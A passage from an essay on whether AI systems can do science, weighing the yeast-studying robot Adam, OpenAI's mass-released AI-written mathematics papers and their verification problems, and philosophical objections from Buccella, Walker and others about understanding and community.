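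Adam proposed the genes, designed the experiments and judged the results, though nobody supposes that it felt anything. If a doctoral student had done that work, her supervisor would say she had done science, if only of a routine kind. A defender of premise 2 can say that King's team did the science and that Adam was their apparatus, as the tank of dry-cleaning fluid was Davis's, but the tank didn't propose, design or judge anything. The defender could reply that the student understands what an enzyme is and Adam doesn't, which is a better objection but needs an account of what understanding is.

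### 722 manuscripts

AI systems can now take on much harder questions than Adam's, but most of the 2026 results are in mathematics. Mathematicians don't test theorems against observations, so these results are better evidence about reasoning than about investigating nature.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model produced the manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, and that people edited at least one of the papers to make it readable.

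OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough (International Business Times Australia, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the company claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

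It isn't clear whether people thought of all the questions. Some mathematicians suspect that the model proposed certain ones, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have come up with questions so specialised or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model also proposed some of its own research questions, which Adam never did.

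About 42% of the main results had a complete proof in the proof assistant Lean, and the rest had not yet been checked. A day after the release, OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company said an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Infobae also reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof.

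Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some serious errors. Other AI-written papers provide evidence for both. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an automated referee, OSVerify, that found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own reviewers had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof, OSVerify found a major error and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. A clean report from an AI reviewer is therefore weak evidence that a proof is right. But a program found these errors, so people aren't the only ones who can do this checking.

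| Step | Adam | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People chose the kind of question, and Adam chose the genes | OpenAI posed the problems, but the model may have proposed some |
| Finding an answer | Adam | The model |
| Testing it | Adam, with some checks by hand | Lean for about 42%, and people or other programs for the rest |
| Writing it up | People | Mostly the model |
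| Deciding what to publish | People | People |
| Correcting it afterwards | People | OpenAI and outside mathematicians |

### What a formal proof leaves open

A proof that Lean accepts may still prove the wrong theorem or differ from the argument in the accompanying paper. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) made a start by comparing selected results. One had a statement that seemed faithful to the problem and 405 Lean files supplied by OpenAI, which were counted but not run for the comparison. Another had no Lean proof and relied partly on an outside paper that no referee had approved.

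A paper's argument can differ from its formal proof. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a model's solution to the famous question of whether the smooth motion of a fluid can break down, concluding that it can. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours formalizing the result in Lean, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued that parts of the paper don't match the Lean proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) gives the example of an estimate that needs four extra derivatives in the paper but five in the formal version. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not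 add up* reports, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists in the mathematicians' sense. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to five outside physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

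In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University disputes OpenAI's claim that the result settles the existence part of the official prize problem. The problem statement excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless its author also establishes certain properties of the theory, and Woit thinks OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind. If he is right, the theorem may be true and the proof correct, but OpenAI has described the result as the answer to a harder question.

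A bigger claim followed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report, also reports that researchers have verified the proof, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence for such a big claim.

### An enzyme and two rejected results

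AI systems have a more modest record outside mathematics. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The *New York Times* then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, how much of the discovery was Claude's. A group in Copenhagen told the newspaper that they had studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, since "helped" could mean anything from finding the decisive clue to refining someone else's idea. But if the group is right, the discovery isn't evidence that a machine can get from a question to an answer without scientists who have already done much of the work.

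Similar disputes have arisen in mathematics. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a related problem about fluids, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas for its Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI denied this. Such disputes affect how much of the research can be attributed to the model, as well as who gets credit, because a model that starts from an unpublished idea has done less than one that had to find it.

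*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) is a better test of what the machine contributed. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, the laborious part of the work, where one might have expected a machine to struggle. But the researchers who had written the papers, and who knew the questions best, rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar. Two cases can't show much about AI research in general, and the companies have since released stronger models.

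### Does AI know only what people tell it?

The philosopher Alessandra Buccella thinks that better results won't turn these systems into scientists. One of the two arguments in her essay, republished by Live Science as *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, is that AI models don't learn directly from the world, but from data that people choose to represent it. Her example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which learnt from structures that biologists had already worked out. She says it provides no new knowledge on its own, and only makes analysing existing information more efficient.

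It seems too harsh to say that AI research systems only analyse data more efficiently. The astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker writes in *The Death Of The Scientist* that AlphaFold 3 learnt from more than 150,000 measured structures and can predict more than 200 million. Most of those predictions are for proteins whose shape nobody had measured. A prediction may need testing before it counts as knowledge, but it is still more than a rearrangement of the data. Johannes Kepler similarly used Tycho Brahe's measurements to work out that the planets move in ellipses, and it would be odd to say that he only analysed Brahe's figures more efficiently.

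Buccella's premise also isn't true of every system. Adam grew its own yeast and measured it. People had already given it a good deal of information about yeast, but students also get a good deal of information from other people. A slightly different version of this worry applies to mathematics, since a model that proves theorems has learnt from centuries of human proofs. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the supposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a victory for human mathematics, because it uses structures that people built. She is surely right that it relies on earlier human work, but mathematicians also rely on their predecessors' work, and we don't usually conclude that they aren't doing mathematics.

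Buccella's other argument is that science is a social practice. Scientists argue over interpretations and agree on standards that reflect social and political values. She holds that science gets its legitimacy from how people "think, feel and act", and that its authority depends on shared human goals, experiences and aspirations. In her view, fully automated science would be a caricature. According to the essay's original title, which appears in Social Science Space's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI "cannot automate science", but in the text she claims only that it is far from doing so and may never manage it.

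This argument conflates why people value science with what makes work scientific. Human goals explain why more people study cancer than count pebbles. But if a machine finds that a drug shrinks tumours, whether the drug works doesn't depend on whether the machine shares anyone's aspirations. Buccella could reply that a finding isn't science until other people have argued about it. But suppose a botanist shipwrecked on an island spends ten years classifying its plants. Even if nobody ever finds her notebooks, she has done science. She learned her standards from a community, so the example doesn't show that science could exist without one. It does suggest that someone trained by a community can do science without its continuing attention, and a model trained on scientists' writing might have acquired some of the same standards.

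### New ideas and shared meanings

Walker expects AI to be useful for what Thomas Kuhn called normal science, the refinement of an existing framework, but doubts that it can replace a framework. Ptolemy's astronomers improved their predictions of the planets by adding more and more small circles to their orbits, and Walker compares this with adding nodes to a machine-learning model. She says Newton's theory won because it explained more, bringing falling objects on Earth and the motions of the planets under one concept. Einstein took seven years to reach the general theory of relativity after seeing that physics had to go beyond the special theory, partly because he found it hard to give up the idea that coordinates directly measure distances. Walker says current AI works only within the concepts that people give it.

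This objection is about competence, and researchers could test it. They could train a system only on physics published before 1905 and see whether it proposed anything like relativity. If it did, it would have done what Walker calls "so far, uniquely human". A failure wouldn't prove that machines can never do it, since almost every physicist of the time failed too.

Walker also thinks that even a good result from a model lacks the effort behind a scientist's theory. In her view, a scientist intentionally tries to explain something and struggles to fit symbols to an intuition. A model's output arrives "already dead" because no "embodied creative act of meaning-making" lies behind it. If she means that the scientist must feel this struggle, her objection is about consciousness and is a version of premise 2. But an unconscious machine might be able to do what she describes if she means only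 that the scientist must try one representation after another until something fits.

Walker's own account of science makes the first reading hard to defend. She points out that nobody can share the private feel of an experience, so it can't become scientific knowledge. Newton recorded F = ma, which "any mind or machine can interpret and apply", whatever its experience, and not what force felt like to him. If science leaves out the feel of Newton's thoughts, a machine without such feelings lacks only something that science wouldn't have included anyway. Walker can reply that the formula came from Newton's private struggle. That may be true, but she would have to show that a formula of this kind can't come from anything else.

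She also argues from the theory of computation. Computers can describe only what is computable, and she thinks this limit applies to whatever people share through language but not to individual minds. Even if she is right about minds, published science is shared through language, so the limit would apply to it as much as to computers. The difference between minds and computers would matter to science only if people needed something uncomputable to find theories that they can write down. That is close to what Penrose claimed and no easier to prove.

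Finally, Walker argues that a society has to decide together which descriptions of the world to adopt, and that nobody knows how AI might take part. Mathematicians are already working this out with OpenAI's results. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee describes a colleague who found one of his favourite problems among the October results but couldn't make sense of the paper. As a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. When Lee asked ChatGPT about one of the prominent results, it dismissed the proof as a "serious hallucination". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that, earlier in the year, mathematicians complained that another ten OpenAI results fell short of academic standards. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics,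 computer science and physics* reports that, for some of its later results, OpenAI asked outside experts to write the explanations and make sure that earlier researchers got credit.

Better systems could write clearly, cite the right people and answer referees' questions, but they can't make mathematicians listen. The Association for Human Mathematics has asked colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, and better proofs wouldn't oblige it to withdraw that request. Walker allows for some change here too, since she calls the negotiation over shared meanings irreducibly human only "for now".

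### What each objection depends on

The title of a May 2026 *Nature* article, *Why AI cannot do good science without humans*, makes a weaker claim than premise 2, because it allows that AI does science with people's help, or does bad science alone. The title fairly describes most systems today, since people still choose most of the questions, supply the laboratories and catch many of the mistakes. But a junior researcher also depends on a supervisor for these things and is still a scientist. In The Washington Post (2026), the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame suggests that mathematicians may in future concentrate on setting directions, inventing definitions and judging which ideas are deep. Those jobs are hard to automate, but none of them obviously depends on feeling.

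| Objection | What it turns on | Could better systems overcome it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI learns about the world through human data (Buccella) | Dependence on people | Largely, by running their own experiments, though they would still have learnt from people first |
| Science rests on shared human life (Buccella) | Membership of a community, and partly consciousness | Not by better results alone |
| AI works within the concepts people give it (Walker) | Competence | Yes |
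| AI doesn't create meaning intentionally (Walker) | Consciousness, if the effort must be felt, and otherwise competence | Only if it needn't be felt |
| AI has no settled part in building consensus (Walker) | Membership of a community | Partly, but people must also accept them |
| AI can't do good science without humans (the *Nature* title) | Dependence on people | Possibly, one task at a time |

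### Can a machine understand its results?

Even a system that met most of these objections might lack understanding, which the doctoral student had and Adam apparently didn't. Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. Scientists would use it, but they would also want to know why its predictions were right. Many philosophers regard that understanding as the main aim of science.

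Some twentieth-century philosophers thought understanding was too psychological to be part of a theory of science. In 2005 Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks offered a definition that avoids this problem by describing what a scientist can do. It has two parts:

- Scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it.
- A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations.

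Suppose someone is about to throw a sealed can onto a bonfire. A friend who knows that a gas consists of moving particles can see the danger at once, without calculating the pressure. Heat makes the particles move faster, so they hit the sides harder and more often, and the can may burst. Someone with a table of temperatures and pressures could give a more exact answer, but might have no idea what to expect if the can had a hole in it.

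Krenn and Champion think this definition can apply to machines because it refers to abilities that others can observe, not to being human. It doesn't refer to experience either. A defender of premise 2 may think it leaves out the most familiar part of understanding, the feeling that everything has fallen into place. But people often have that feeling about explanations that turn out to be wrong. If the friend felt nothing and still shouted a warning for the right reason, it would be hard to say what she had failed to understand about the can.

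In *Science Needs Scientists*, Iulia Georgescu draws a different conclusion from de Regt's work. She points out that a theory's intelligibility depends on its user's skills, and infers that understanding still requires human investigators. A reader of her essay asks why a second AI system, built to apply the first one's discoveries, couldn't be the user. Georgescu's premise supports this objection, since a machine might have the skills to make a theory intelligible to it and to nobody else. The premise does imply that people won't understand a machine's theory unless they learn to use it themselves.

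That has already become a practical problem. Krenn's group built a program called Theseus that designs quantum optics experiments and represents them as simple graphs. When it solved a problem about entangling particles of light, the researchers saw why the solution worked and extended it to more complicated cases without rerunning the whole search. By de Regt and Dieks's standard, they had understood it. But another of their programs produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that should in theory be more sensitive than the best human designs. The researchers could confirm this by calculation, but after half a year they still couldn't see why the designs worked. The number theorist Dongryul Kim describes a similar situation in geometry, where OpenAI's claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture has simplified his work, although he doesn't know whether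 anyone understands it.

None of this shows whether the machines understand their own results. The phrase "without doing exact calculations" is hard to apply to them. A person who sees that the can will burst clearly hasn't solved the equations, but everything a computer does is calculation of some kind. Someone would have to distinguish a program that grasps the general pattern from one that works out each case very quickly. Researchers might look for the difference inside the model, as they did with the question about Dallas, but we find out what colleagues know without examining their neurons, and Krenn and Champion doubt that looking inside a model is the best way for people to learn from it.

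They propose instead to test a machine by whether it can teach, an idea they relate to Turing's test. A machine that understood a new detector should be able to explain it to physicists, answer their questions and set them exercises, until the physicists could predict for themselves what would happen if somebody moved a mirror. The test is demanding for a new discovery because the machine couldn't pass it by repeating a textbook explanation.

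Failing the test would prove less than passing it. The pupils might be too slow, or the idea too complicated for any human to hold in mind, just as a good physicist may fail to explain her work to a child. Krenn and Champion also concede that nobody could apply the test on a large scale, because it needs human pupils, who take weeks or months to learn something difficult. If physicists needed half a year for each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, they would take 186 years to find out whether the model understood its answers. Krenn and Champion would like to replace the test with a measure of understanding that a program could calculate, and then build machines designed to increase it, much as others have done with curiosity, but they have no such measure yet.
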